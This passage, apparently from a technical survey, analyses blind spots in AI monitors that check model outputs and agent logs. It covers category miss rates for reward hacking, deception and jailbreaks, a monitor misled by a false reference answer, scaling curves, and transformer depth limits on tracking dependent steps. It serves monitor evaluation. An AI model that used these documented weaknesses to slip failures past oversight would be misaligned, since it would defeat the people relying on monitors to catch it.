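| Jailbreaks | 93 / 91 | 91 / 89 | 67 / 70 |
| Privacy | 75 / 64 | 72 / 33 | 67 / 8 |
| Deception | 49 / 46 | 41 / 65 | 59 / 56 |
| Reward hacking | 18 / 41 | 11 / 58 | 41 / 3 |
| Average of all 11 | 70 / 67 | 53 / 53 | 68 / 55 |

OwlSight averages 70 on specific descriptions, with scores ranging from 18 to 97. Yan and colleagues describe the general-purpose models as substantially larger, so OwlSight's advantage over them must come mostly from training. The same is true on Scruples, a sycophancy test on which OpenAI had found its own models very hard to monitor. In one version, with the specific description, OwlSight scored 60 and four general-purpose models scored between 15 and 27.

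A low score in this table doesn't establish a blind spot, because it could come from false alarms as easily as from misses. Yan and colleagues set one threshold per monitor and used it for every category. In a separate check on sabotage, OwlSight gave an average score of 1.00 when the stated behaviour applied and 0.83 when they replaced it with a behaviour that didn't. It ranked the right description higher in 99% of pairs, but a threshold of 0.5 would probably have flagged most cases of both kinds. Broadening the description also changed the reward-hacking scores, cutting Qwen3.8-Flash's from 41 to 3 and raising GPT-5.6 Luna's from 11 to 58.

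Yan and colleagues use the 4B monitor in their main comparison, but they also trained one on Qwen3.5-9B, from the same family. Comparing the two monitors' misses by category could reveal a blind spot that the larger one still has. However, two models, one just over twice the size of the other, can't establish a trend.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of failure that most tests combine. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step. These 24 resemble reward hacking in one respect, since the output looks fine and the fault is in how the model got there.

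Eight monitors, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read the solutions with and without a reference answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. The reference raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. With the reference, they caught 30 percentage points more of the errors in solutions with wrong answers. They caught 8 points fewer of the errors in the 24 solutions with right answers (95% interval from 20 fewer to 3 more), which is only weak evidence that the reference hurt there.

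Most of the gain could come from comparing the two answers. A program that only compared them would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this set and catch none of the 24. An evaluator who supplied the reference answer would also see little benefit from a stronger monitor. Fable 5 was far better than Qwen3-32B without the reference, but with it Qwen3-32B caught 96% of the wrong-answer solutions and Fable 5 caught 99%.

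Results without the reference are more useful for comparing weak and strong monitors. The last column below is each monitor's total minus its flags on wrong-answer solutions, so the counts are approximate.

| Monitor | Sound solutions flagged | Wrong-answer solutions flagged | Right answer, false step: flagged out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92% | 99% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26% | 37% | 6–7 |
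| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 84% | 13–14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4% | 83% | 9–12 |

DeepSeek flagged nearly every solution, so it caught nearly all the flawed ones. Qwen2.5-72B flagged solutions with right answers but false steps about as often as sound solutions, so it shows no sign of detecting the false steps. Gemini and Fable 5 flagged them much more often than sound solutions. Greater capability therefore seems to help with this category, but not as much as with wrong answers. The two stronger monitors missed about 17% of wrong-answer solutions and roughly half of those with right answers but false steps, whereas Qwen2.5-72B missed 63% and about 73%. The weak category stands out more in the better monitors, as type C did in the invented example.

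Twenty-four solutions are too few for precise estimates. The 95% interval for Gemini's share runs from about 35% to 75%. That is below Gemini's 84% on wrong answers, but the interval is too wide to distinguish Gemini from Fable 5. The monitors also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

Many of the errors were also minor. In 8 of the 24 solutions, the model made the mistake while exploring an approach or later repaired it. In 7 the mistake concerned a side claim, and in another 7 it was an algebra or arithmetic slip that didn't affect the result. Only 2 had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer, so a monitor that passed the other 22 wouldn't necessarily be bad at catching serious failures. The labels are also uncertain, because the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 after human annotators and a debate between two language models had produced separate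 verdicts.

The strong monitors were easy to mislead. Yeadon and colleagues replaced the true reference with the solution's own wrong answer and again described it as known to be correct. Gemini then flagged only 27% of the wrong-answer solutions, and Fable 5 flagged 19%. Both did worse than Qwen2.5-72B had with no reference. Without a reference, seven monitors had found the exact first error in a total of 177 cases. With the false reference, they passed 98 of those.

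Trusting an answer described as correct is reasonable, so this isn't simply a lack of ability. But it means an operator can create a blind spot by giving a good monitor bad information, and a more capable monitor may be no safer.

### Reading a curve of misses against size

With more than two sizes, an evaluator can fit a curve to the miss rate for one category of failure. A common form is

E(N) = floor + A/N^a

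N is the number of parameters, in billions. The floor is the miss rate that remains however large the model gets. A is the part of the miss rate that growth can remove, measured at 1 billion parameters, and a sets how quickly that part shrinks. If the floor is 0.20, A is 0.40 and a is 0.5, the miss rate is 60% at 1 billion parameters. Each fourfold increase in size halves the removable part, so the miss rate falls to 40% at 4 billion parameters, 30% at 16 billion and 25% at 64 billion.

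The miss rate should be measured at the same false-alarm rate for every monitor size and plotted separately for each category of failure. In the invented example, type C made up 10% of failures, and both monitors missed 90% of it. If still larger monitors also missed 90% of type C but caught everything else, the overall miss rate would level off at 9%. With the same monitors, it would level off at 45% if type C made up half of all failures.

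Estimating the floor is hard. If three sizes increase by the same factor each time, the removable part shrinks by the same factor at each step, so the three miss rates determine the floor:

floor = (E₁E₃ − E₂²) / (E₁ + E₃ − 2E₂)

Miss rates of 60%, 40% and 30% give an estimated floor of 20%. Suppose each rate comes from 200 failures, so the middle monitor missed 80. With 84 misses, the estimated floor would drop to 6%, and with 76 it would rise to about 25%. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of four misses.

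A fourth size helps, but not necessarily enough. The next table compares the curve above with one that has no floor:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.20 + 0.40/N^0.5 | 0.60/N^0.22 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 40.0% | 44.2% | 4.2 |
| 16 | 30.0% | 32.6% | 2.6 |
| 64 | 25.0% | 24.0% | −1.0 |
| 1,024 | 21.3% | 13.1% | −8.2 |

Across the first four sizes, the curves differ by at most 4.2 points. With 200 failures per size, the standard error of a miss rate near 40% is about 3.5 points, so the largest difference is 1.2 standard errors. An evaluator couldn't reliably tell which curve was right. Yet under the first curve, most of the blind spot remains however large the monitor gets, while under the second it is a parametric limit that growth would slowly remove.

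At 1,024 billion parameters, the curves give miss rates of 21% and 13%, a gap of nearly three standard errors with the same 200 failures. The evaluator would need about 1,200 failures to get an equally clear result from the 4-billion-parameter model. Testing one much larger model can therefore be more informative than using a bigger test set, but few families include a model that large.

The curve shows only how the miss rate changes when an operator adds parameters and keeps the rest of the family's recipe the same. Even if the miss rate levels off at a well-measured floor, the architecture may not be the cause, because limits in information, procedure or training can also produce a floor.

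### Error floors in models that read images

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, fitted curves of this kind by task and skill. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images, so the results concern errors in solving, not missed failures. They tested 26 models from the InternVL and QwenVL families, whose language backbones have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The backbone is the part that reads the question together with visual tokens, the pieces into which the model converts an image. The researchers varied image size as well as model size, and gave each its own term:

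L(N, R) = floor + A/N^α + B/R^β

L is the error rate and R is the number of visual tokens. In this version, the floor is the error that would remain with a backbone of unlimited size and unlimited visual tokens. Over 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size, the curves explained about 90% of the variation in error. A version that multiplied the two effects fit the data clearly worse.

| | Perception questions | Reasoning questions |
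|---|---|---|
| Average fitted floor | 7.3% | 15.5% |
| Fits with a floor of 20% or more | 20% | 33% |
| Fits with a floor of 1% or less | 72% | 53% |
| Questions below 20% accuracy across the grid | 26.5% | 42.2% |

The average floor was higher for reasoning questions than for perception questions, but the median for both was 0.1%, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. A minority of fits with high floors accounts for the difference in averages. The percentages imply that five of 25 perception fits and five of 15 reasoning fits had a floor of at least 20%, which is weak evidence for a general gap between perception and reasoning.

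The last row of the table comes from Zhao and colleagues, who formed 19,890 trajectories, each tracking one question through one series of models, such as Qwen2.5-VL. In 30.7% of these trajectories, accuracy over all model and image sizes was below 20%. The researchers describe these questions as staying wrong at every scale.

This classification is too strict in some cases. Each InternVL series has six model sizes. If only the largest model answers a question correctly, and does so at every image size, the average accuracy is 17%, and the trajectory counts as out of reach even though the largest model solved the question. Such cases can't be typical, because the probability of the correct answer on out-of-reach trajectories rose by an average of only 1.4 percentage points between the quarter of settings with the least compute and the quarter with the most. It rose by 24 points in the middle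 group, where accuracy was between 20% and 90%.

The small average increase also combines rises and falls. Among the trajectories below 20%, the probability of the correct answer rose by more than 5 points in 32% of them and fell by more than 5 points in 28%. If monitors behave the same way, a larger one could catch some of the smaller one's misses in a category and add new ones, leaving the miss rate the same.

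Zhao and colleagues then divided the questions more finely, by the skill they required and the type of scene. Skill explained 37% of the variation in the fitted floors, and scene type explained 8%. The worst combination, reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes, had a floor of 78%, while the average floors for aerial images and for scene reasoning were both about 23%.

The highest of 33 uncertain estimates is likely to be somewhat too high. But this skill also had the lowest observed accuracy on aerial images in every compute quarter except the lowest, so the weakness doesn't come only from the fit. An evaluator who grouped a monitor's failures only by skill or only by scene could easily overlook a blind spot like this.

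According to Zhao and colleagues, InternVL and QwenVL gain similarly from a larger backbone but very differently from more visual tokens. The backbone gains are only relatively similar, with a median exponent of 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for QwenVL, excluding three QwenVL fits that hit the upper search limit. Doubling the backbone would remove about 12% of the reducible error for InternVL and 34% for QwenVL.

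The difference for visual tokens is much larger but much harder to measure. QwenVL resizes the whole image, so its token count grew between 34-fold and 88-fold when the image size rose from 224 to 2,048 pixels. InternVL cuts the image into at most 12 tiles and chooses the layout mainly by the image's shape, so the same increase left its number of tiles unchanged for 70% of questions.

QwenVL's median exponent for visual tokens was 0.17. For InternVL, nine of the 12 fits hit the upper limit of 10, and the other three had a median of 4.66. InternVL's token count varied too little to estimate how quickly its error falls with more tokens. If a monitor that reads screenshots also gives its backbone almost the same number of tokens for large and small images, a sharper screenshot may not help.

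The effect of backbone size isn't fully isolated either. Zhao and colleagues count only the language backbone's parameters, but larger models in a series often have a different vision encoder too. Swapping the encoder by itself helps separate the two effects ("Experiments that tell the causes of a blind spot apart").

### Sudden jumps and reversals

All of these curves rely on error falling smoothly with size, which it doesn't do on many tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and compared performance on each with how well the models predicted ordinary text, which usually improves steadily as models and training data grow. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.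 Performance in one category of a monitor's failures could plausibly follow any of these patterns, and so could the number of repeated errors, which didn't fall with size in Tan and colleagues' results ("Larger verifiers judging answers from their own family").

A monitor's miss rate could stay flat as the monitor grows, then drop suddenly. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor that can't recognise a category at all will miss about 95% of it. Several small models in a family might all miss about that much, while a larger one might recognise the category and miss far less. An evaluator who had only the small models could wrongly conclude that larger ones would have the same blind spot.

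The miss rate could also rise as the monitor grows. A larger monitor might accept more failures because they match its criteria for sound work more closely, or because it has learned a misconception more thoroughly. A curve with positive A and positive a can only fall, so it can't represent this. Fitting it would probably produce a nearly flat line and hide the decline in performance.

The trend can also depend on how researchers set up the test. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found noticeably different trends on three of them. On one of the three, a test of common-sense knowledge, performance changed direction in one study and improved smoothly in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. On another task, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in overall quality. An operator who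 compares an 8B monitor with a 14B one could miss a trend for the same reason.

More flexible curves may not solve this. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested ways to predict a model's accuracy on 66 tasks later in its training. The average error was 3.56 percentage points for a standard S-shaped curve and 1.99 for a neural network trained on earlier results. They also tried a curve that allows a break between two trends. Both curves' errors were about four times as large on model families outside the fitted data as on new runs of familiar models, even though both were given the true loss at the point they were predicting.

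The neural network did better on the new families and also gave a range for each prediction. Its 80% ranges contained the true result 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. But it learned from 9,504 records of accuracy during training. A similar predictor for monitors would need miss rates by category from many models, which would take a lot of work to collect. These predictions also follow one model through training, so they don't directly test how performance changes between a small model and a larger one.

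### Wrong labels that look like a floor

Mistakes in the answer key, which can turn a verifier's correct verdicts into apparent misses, can also make a miss rate level off. Let w be the share of supposed failures that are actually sound, m the monitor's true miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The measured miss rate is then

(1 − w)m + w(1 − f)

As the monitor improves, m approaches zero and the measured rate approaches w(1 − f). This remainder looks just like a floor. It would also look like inherited blind spots, because every good monitor in the family would accept the same mislabelled cases.

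Even a well-known benchmark can have many faulty reference answers. Yeadon and colleagues took their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for the best models. Of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or didn't make physical sense. They corrected the reference answers for 14 of the 79 questions they kept, so these mistakes shouldn't distort their results much.

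Suppose that no such corrections are made, 16 of 100 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 65% of questions correctly, whether or not the reference is right. The model makes 35 real errors and gives about 10 correct answers that are marked wrong. If none of the real errors matches a wrong reference, the evaluator records about 45 failures, 23% of which are actually correct answers. A detector that flags every real error and 5% of correct answers would appear to miss about 22% of the recorded failures.

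That is close to the 20% floor in the two-curve example, but here it is unrelated to the monitor. The problem grows as the monitored model becomes more accurate. At 90% accuracy, about 59% of the recorded failures would be sound.

Faulty labels might also explain some of the trajectories in Zhao and colleagues' study that stayed below 20% accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, a better model should choose the keyed answer less often, which may be one reason the probability of the "correct" answer sometimes fell with scale. An evaluator can check for this by having experts re-examine the failures that the largest monitor accepts, without telling them the original label or which monitor accepted the case. The experts should also re-examine a sample of the failures it caught, because correcting only the apparent misses would make the monitor look better than it is.

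## What a transformer cannot compute, and which kinds of growth help

If the labels are right and the miss rate still levels off, the monitor's architecture is one possible cause. A fitted curve can't show this, but complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, provides a separate argument for it when each step of a check depends on the result of the one before.

### One pass is a fixed number of parallel steps

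A monitor that reads a log and immediately gives its verdict makes a single forward pass. All the tokens go through the first layer in parallel, then the second, and so on. At each token, a layer can use only what the previous layers computed for that token and the ones before it. A 40-layer model therefore has 40 rounds of computation regardless of the log's length. A longer log only adds computation within each round.

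Complexity theorists model this kind of computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. The gates used here are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length n and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

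*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰. The proofs assume that the number of bits per value grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the number of tokens in the input. They replace each part of a layer with a small circuit of constant depth, using majority gates for attention because it averages over up to n tokens. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has constant depth.

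TC⁰ still includes counting, sorting and multiplication. It also includes checking whether an irreversible action came before the user's confirmation, because this only requires comparing positions in the log. The theory therefore doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Flash missed such violations in the Claw-Eval comparison.

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe it is, but any claim that a fixed-depth transformer can't do a particular polynomial-time check on inputs of every length depends on an unproved conjecture of this kind.

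### A log of swapped access rights

Suppose that five accounts, A to E, each hold a different access right, and that each line of a log records two accounts exchanging their rights. A monitor has to say who holds the right to delete backups at the end. A holds it at the start, and the log has four lines:

1. A and B swap.
2. B and C swap.
3. A and D swap.
4. C and E swap.

The right goes from A to B, then to C. Line 3 doesn't affect it, and line 4 passes it to E. If line 2 came before line 1, the right would end up with B, so the monitor can't just count how often each pair swaps.

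Following the right like this takes one step per line, and each step needs the result of the last. A parallel method can combine the lines in pairs instead. But whatever part of the computation handles lines 3 and 4 doesn't yet know who holds the right after line 2, so it has to work out the result for all five accounts:

| Holder before these lines | Holder after lines 1–2 | Holder after lines 3–4 | Holder after all four lines |
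|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | D | E |
| B | A | B | D |
| C | B | E | B |
| D | D | A | A |
| E | E | C | C |

The first round fills in the second and third columns at the same time, each from its own two lines. The second round combines them. If A is the first holder, the second column gives C, and the row for C in the third column gives E.

Each round halves the number of pieces. A log of 16 lines becomes 8 pieces, then 4, 2 and 1, so it takes 4 rounds. A log of 256 lines takes 8 rounds, and one of 4,096 lines takes 12. In general, this method needs log₂(n) rounds for a log of n lines, rounded up. The number of rounds grows very slowly as logs get longer, but the number of layers in a given model stays the same.

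If the usual conjectures hold, even a cleverer method could not trace the rights in a fixed number of rounds within TC⁰. Theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes the problem of composing a long series of even permutations of five items, which are the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Exactly four swaps can produce any of these, with the same swap made twice in a row as filler where needed. Someone could therefore rewrite any such series as a log four times as long, and solve the original problem by finding where all five rights end up. If a fixed-depth method could trace one right, five copies side by side could trace them all. For four or fewer accounts, there are known methods within TC⁰.

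### Width, depth and written reasoning

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) compares three ways to give a transformer more computation as the input gets longer.

Widening a transformer without adding layers keeps it in TC⁰, even if its width grows as n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. Adding blank "padding" tokens, which give the model more positions to compute in, doesn't take it out of TC⁰ either. If the access-rights problem is outside TC⁰, solving it by widening alone would require the width to grow faster than every power of n, which is impractical for long logs.

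Adding layers works much better. The access-rights problem is a regular language, meaning a problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading one symbol at a time. Here the state is the current holder of the right. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for any regular language, some transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers handles inputs of length n (the brackets mean rounding up). If each swap is one token, 21 layers are enough for 16 swaps, 37 for 256 and 53 for 4,096.

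The third way is to let the model write a chain of thought, but this adds power only if the chain is long enough. If the number of tokens in the chain grows only like log n, the transformer remains in TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can write down the holder after every line, so each note depends only on the previous note and one line of the log. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with idealised attention can compute any linear-time function with a chain of this length. If the number of tokens can grow as a power of n, they can solve exactly the problems in PTIME.

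For 4,096 lines, log₂(n) is 12, while writing a note after every line makes 4,096 notes. A monitor that can reliably follow 32 swaps in one pass only needs to write down the holder after every 32 lines, which makes 128 notes.

Some checks probably need more than a few extra layers. Suppose a company's rules all have the form "an account with rights X and Y also gets right Z", and the monitor must decide whether an account can end up with administrator rights. This is a Horn-clause problem. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even transformers whose depth grows like log n can't solve such problems in general, unless another widely believed conjecture is false. To solve them, a monitor would have to write out the derivation or run a program.

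These theorems concern what suitable weights could compute, and training might not find such weights. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained small transformers on the even-permutation problem with sequences of up to 1,024 steps. One series had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, while the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. They recorded the longest sequence on which the best training run still reached 95% accuracy. The lines they fitted to the two series give these values:

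| Layers | Width | Longest sequence, from the fitted lines |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 9 |
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 55 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

The 6-layer model with a width of 1,024 and the 24-layer model with a width of 512 have about the same number of parameters in their layers, yet the deeper one follows sequences ten times as long. Doubling the width adds about 7 steps to the length a model can follow, while adding about 5 layers doubles that length. The width series has only four points, and the models were trained only on this problem, so the numbers don't carry over to a language model. But the results show that the theoretical difference between depth and width can appear in trained models of modest size.

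### What a larger sibling gains

The formula for the number of layers also shows what a larger model from the same family could gain:

| Model | Layers | Longest log the formula covers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 32 swaps |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 32 swaps |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 128 swaps |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 256 swaps |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 16,384 swaps |

(The introduction to Merrill and Sabharwal's paper gives longer limits, 107 steps for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80. Those figures leave out the rounding in the formula. With it, the limits are 64 and about 262,000.)

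For each of these lengths, some set of weights in an idealised transformer with that many layers would solve the problem, but the lengths don't describe what the Qwen models can do. A better construction might cover longer logs with the same number of layers. Also, a real log line takes up several tokens, not one.

Under the formula, extra parameters increase the covered length only when they come with extra layers. Going from 0.6B to 1.7B nearly triples the parameters but adds no layers, so the formula gives the same covered length. Going from 14B to 32B little more than doubles the parameters but adds 24 layers, which makes the covered length 64 times greater. In the Pythia family, the larger of the two models described earlier has fewer layers, so the formula gives it a shorter covered length than the smaller one.

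A larger model in a family is usually deeper as well as wider, so it can raise this kind of limit. It can't remove the limit, because its number of layers is also fixed. This may not matter to an operator whose logs never exceed a few hundred dependent steps. But if log length has no upper bound, logs with too many dependent swaps could remain a blind spot at every model size, though deeper models would handle more swaps before failing.

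This also makes a parametric limit harder to distinguish from an architectural one, because depth is part of the architecture but developers change it whenever they release a larger size. If Qwen3-32B catches failures that Qwen3-14B misses, the extra layers could be the reason, and a wider version of Qwen3-14B with the same 40 layers might still miss them.

An operator may want to know whether data from a confidential file could have reached an outside address through a chain of copies. This is a graph-connectivity problem, with locations as nodes and copies as links. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction first finds all pairs of nodes joined by a direct link, then those joined by a path of up to 2 links, then 4, then 8. It needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n nodes, so 32 layers would be enough for 128 nodes, although having too few layers isn't always the only obstacle.

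However, it also needs n³ padding tokens to hold the intermediate results, or about 2.1 million for a graph of 128 nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the limit for an 80-layer model, 2.1 billion nodes, as practically unbounded, but no context window could hold the padding for a graph that large.

### Depth against width in general-purpose settings

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, compared deep and wide models on a less artificial task. They trained 54 transformers to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and the models wrote out their searches, including dead ends. At each of three scales, a deep and a wide model had the same number of parameters in their layers. At the largest scale, the deep model had 48 layers and a width of 768, and the wide one had 12 layers and a width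 of 1,536.

The outcome depended on how the models encoded token positions. With absolute encoding, which gives every position its own vector, the deep models scored higher in all 18 comparisons at the two larger scales, by up to 11.25 percentage points. With rotary encoding (RoPE), which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, the gap at the largest scale was below one percentage point in every comparison. The Llama and Qwen3 families use RoPE, so the RoPE result is more relevant to them.

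Zhang and colleagues present their results as support for a depth limit. They found that doubling the width at a fixed depth changed the best accuracy by less than a point, but the best accuracies at 12, 24 and 48 layers were also within one point of each other on each test set. The models could write at most 512 tokens, and the searches used as a reference found the answer within that limit on less than half of the problems. The token limit may therefore explain why accuracy stopped rising at a little over 50%.

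The depth limit in the paper's theory is also partly an assumption. Zhang and colleagues compare backtracking in a search to matching nested brackets, and assume that the depth of nesting a model can resolve grows in proportion to its number of layers. Bracket matching is in TC⁰, so the results on fixed-depth transformers don't imply this relationship. All 54 models stay below the ceiling curve, but the researchers fitted that curve to those same models. Each model was trained only once.

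Adding layers can even make a model worse. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers on web text and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. At a width of 512, going from 16 to 24 layers raised the loss from 3.435 to 3.468, although the deeper model had 25% more parameters. Of the two largest models, the one with 64 layers also had a higher loss (2.417) than the one with 32 (2.298). They attribute this to the training signal weakening as it passes back through many layers, so that the earliest layers learn poorly.

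This evidence has several weaknesses:

- Every model had a single run with the same random seed, and the researchers used one peak learning rate throughout, which may not have suited the deepest models.
- The comparison of the two largest models is not quite even. In most places the paper gives the 64-layer model 7% fewer parameters than the 32-layer one, while one passage gives it slightly more.
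- The proposed rule for the greatest useful depth fits the larger models badly. For a width of 2,432 it gives about 19 layers, but the best of the models with around 3 billion parameters had that width and 40 layers.

Even if extra layers raise the loss, this doesn't contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's result. Web text contains few problems like the swap log, so a model could get worse at predicting text on average while getting better at following long chains of dependent steps. But if width is the most efficient way to lower the loss, developers have a reason to expand a family mostly in width, even though width helps least with this kind of check. Qwen3 grew mostly in width between 0.6B and 14B.

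### Why the theory may not describe real monitors

The theorems concern the worst case as inputs grow without bound. For logs of a fixed maximum length, some constant-depth circuit can give the right answer every time, if only by storing the answer for every possible log. The theorems therefore don't prove that a particular model must fail on a log of, say, 500 lines.

Real logs may also be much easier to follow than the swap log. Most systems record who received a right, as in "C now holds the right to delete backups", so the monitor only has to find the last such line, however long the log is. Changes that depend on an earlier state, such as swaps, are harder, but the monitor has to work through all of them only if no later line records the result.

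In practice, language models tend to fail much sooner than the theory suggests. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters on nested function calls. For example, one function might return its input plus 2, and the next might call that function and add 3. The models had to give the value within eight tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. The prompts were the same length however many functions the chain contained.

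Accuracy was between 88% and 100% for one function, at most 52% for a chain of four, and at most 15% for a chain of eight. Combining eight steps in pairs takes only three rounds, and models of this size have dozens of layers, so the kind of layer shortage the theorems describe probably doesn't explain the drop.

Larger siblings didn't always do better either. Here is the longest chain that each model could solve at least 80% of the time:

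| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 1 function | 14B: 1 function | 32B: 3 functions |
| Qwen3 | 8B: 1 function | 14B: 2 functions | 32B: 1 function |

Qwen3-32B has 24 more layers than Qwen3-14B but solved a shorter chain. Each model had 100 problems per length, so one close to the 80% mark could easily land on either side of it. Even so, the extra layers clearly didn't give Qwen3-32B anything close to the advantage the formula allows.

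A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues points to training as a cause. They trained small transformers with 2 to 12 layers to match brackets in nested plans, all 194 tokens long. Models trained on plans with up to 2 levels of nesting could solve plans about 2 levels deep at least half the time. By the same measure, those trained on up to 8 levels reached 9 to 12. The number of layers made no systematic difference. The nesting in the training data limited the depth these models could handle, and retraining at the same size moved that limit.

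Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, go further and conclude that failures in long chains of reasoning are not fundamental to the architecture. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on logic problems whose proofs had a chosen depth. The number of training steps needed for 90% accuracy rose as a power of the depth, with an exponent between 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took about 2 to 6 times as many steps, and training worked at every depth they tested.

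This is good evidence against a hard limit for models that reason before they answer. It doesn't contradict the theorems, because this kind of reinforcement learning rewards whole responses, which can include a chain of thought, and a long enough chain of thought takes a transformer beyond TC⁰. It doesn't show that the trend continues to much greater depths, but it does mean that an operator whose monitor fails on long chains shouldn't assume more training would be useless.

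Many monitors aren't limited to a single pass. A reasoning model can write down who holds a right after every few lines. A monitor that can run code can solve the access-rights problem with a short program, whatever the monitor's depth. The theory is most relevant to monitors that answer immediately, such as a first filter that uses little compute, or the monitors in Xu's experiments, which had almost no room to reason. A probe that reads a middle layer, like the lie detector in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study, can use only about half of the model's layers for each token.

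### The pattern to look for

If a monitor's misses come from too few sequential steps, its miss rate should be low for short chains of dependent steps and rise towards the level of guessing as the chains get longer. The chain length at which it approaches that level should be much greater in a sibling with more layers and barely different in one that is only wider. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B would be convenient for testing the effect of width alone.

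An evaluator has to vary the number of dependent steps separately from input length, because long inputs cause misses for other reasons too. In Xu's leak task, two monitors did much worse in longer sessions, although comparing a value across two runs takes few sequential steps at any length. The function-call prompts avoid this problem by filling the unused space with comments. For the access-rights log, the evaluator could keep the length at 256 lines and vary how many are swaps rather than harmless reads.

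Written reasoning should also help. A monitor that notes the current holder every few lines should improve a great deal, and much more than one that writes the same number of meaningless filler tokens, since padding leaves a fixed-depth transformer in TC⁰. In the function-call experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the models work out one function at a time, with each result passed to a fresh call. On chains of eight, this raised the accuracy of eight of the models from 1–15% to 43–99%. But splitting up a check works only if the monitor can do each part reliably. The other three models, all from the OLMo 2 family, stayed at 6% or below, and even with this help they made many mistakes on chains of two.

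A training limit can produce most of the same pattern. The small models that learned to match brackets also failed as nesting increased, and splitting deeper plans into shallow parts raised their success rate from at most 4% to an average of at least 98.7%. Their limit depended on the training data and not on the number of layers, which showed that training was the cause. So if a monitor's miss rate rises and written reasoning brings it down, the monitor can't do enough dependent steps in one pass, but either the architecture or the training could be responsible.

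Retraining on longer chains is one way to find out. Another is to compare the monitor with a non-transformer trained on the same data, such as one of the recurrent designs that Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) survey in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*. A tokenizer or image encoder that discards a detail also creates an architectural limit, but this would cause misses on short inputs as well as long ones, and it requires a different test (see "Experiments that tell the causes of a blind spot apart").

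## Experiments that tell the causes of a blind spot apart

Suppose a monitor misses about 80% of one kind of failure at every size its developer offers. Its miss rate is a function M(N, A, D, R) of the number of parameters N, the architecture A, the training data D and the training recipe R. Within a family, N changes while the other three stay roughly the same. A flat curve therefore shows only that M barely depends on N for one combination of A, D and R. It doesn't show that transformers can't detect this kind of failure, because with better data M might fall at every size, or start to fall as N grows.

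Testing a second model family doesn't separate the causes of a blind spot. If Llama monitors catch what Qwen monitors miss, the reason could be training data, training recipe or model design. If detection doesn't improve with model size in either family, the cause could be the transformer architecture or the large amount of web text they share.

To find the cause of a blind spot, an evaluator has to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. It also helps to measure a second category of failure, because a change that lowers every miss rate equally improves the monitor but doesn't explain why it missed one category so much more often than the rest.

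### Failures to notice what is missing

Omissions are a good test case because language models miss them much more often than additions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied models that check AI-written medical notes against the transcript of the consultation. They made flawed copies of correct notes, removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. Eight versions of a judge, all based on the same GPT model, ranked the flawed copy below the correct note 79–94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one was removed. Guessing would give 50%. The transcript contained every removed fact, so a lack of evidence can't explain the difference.

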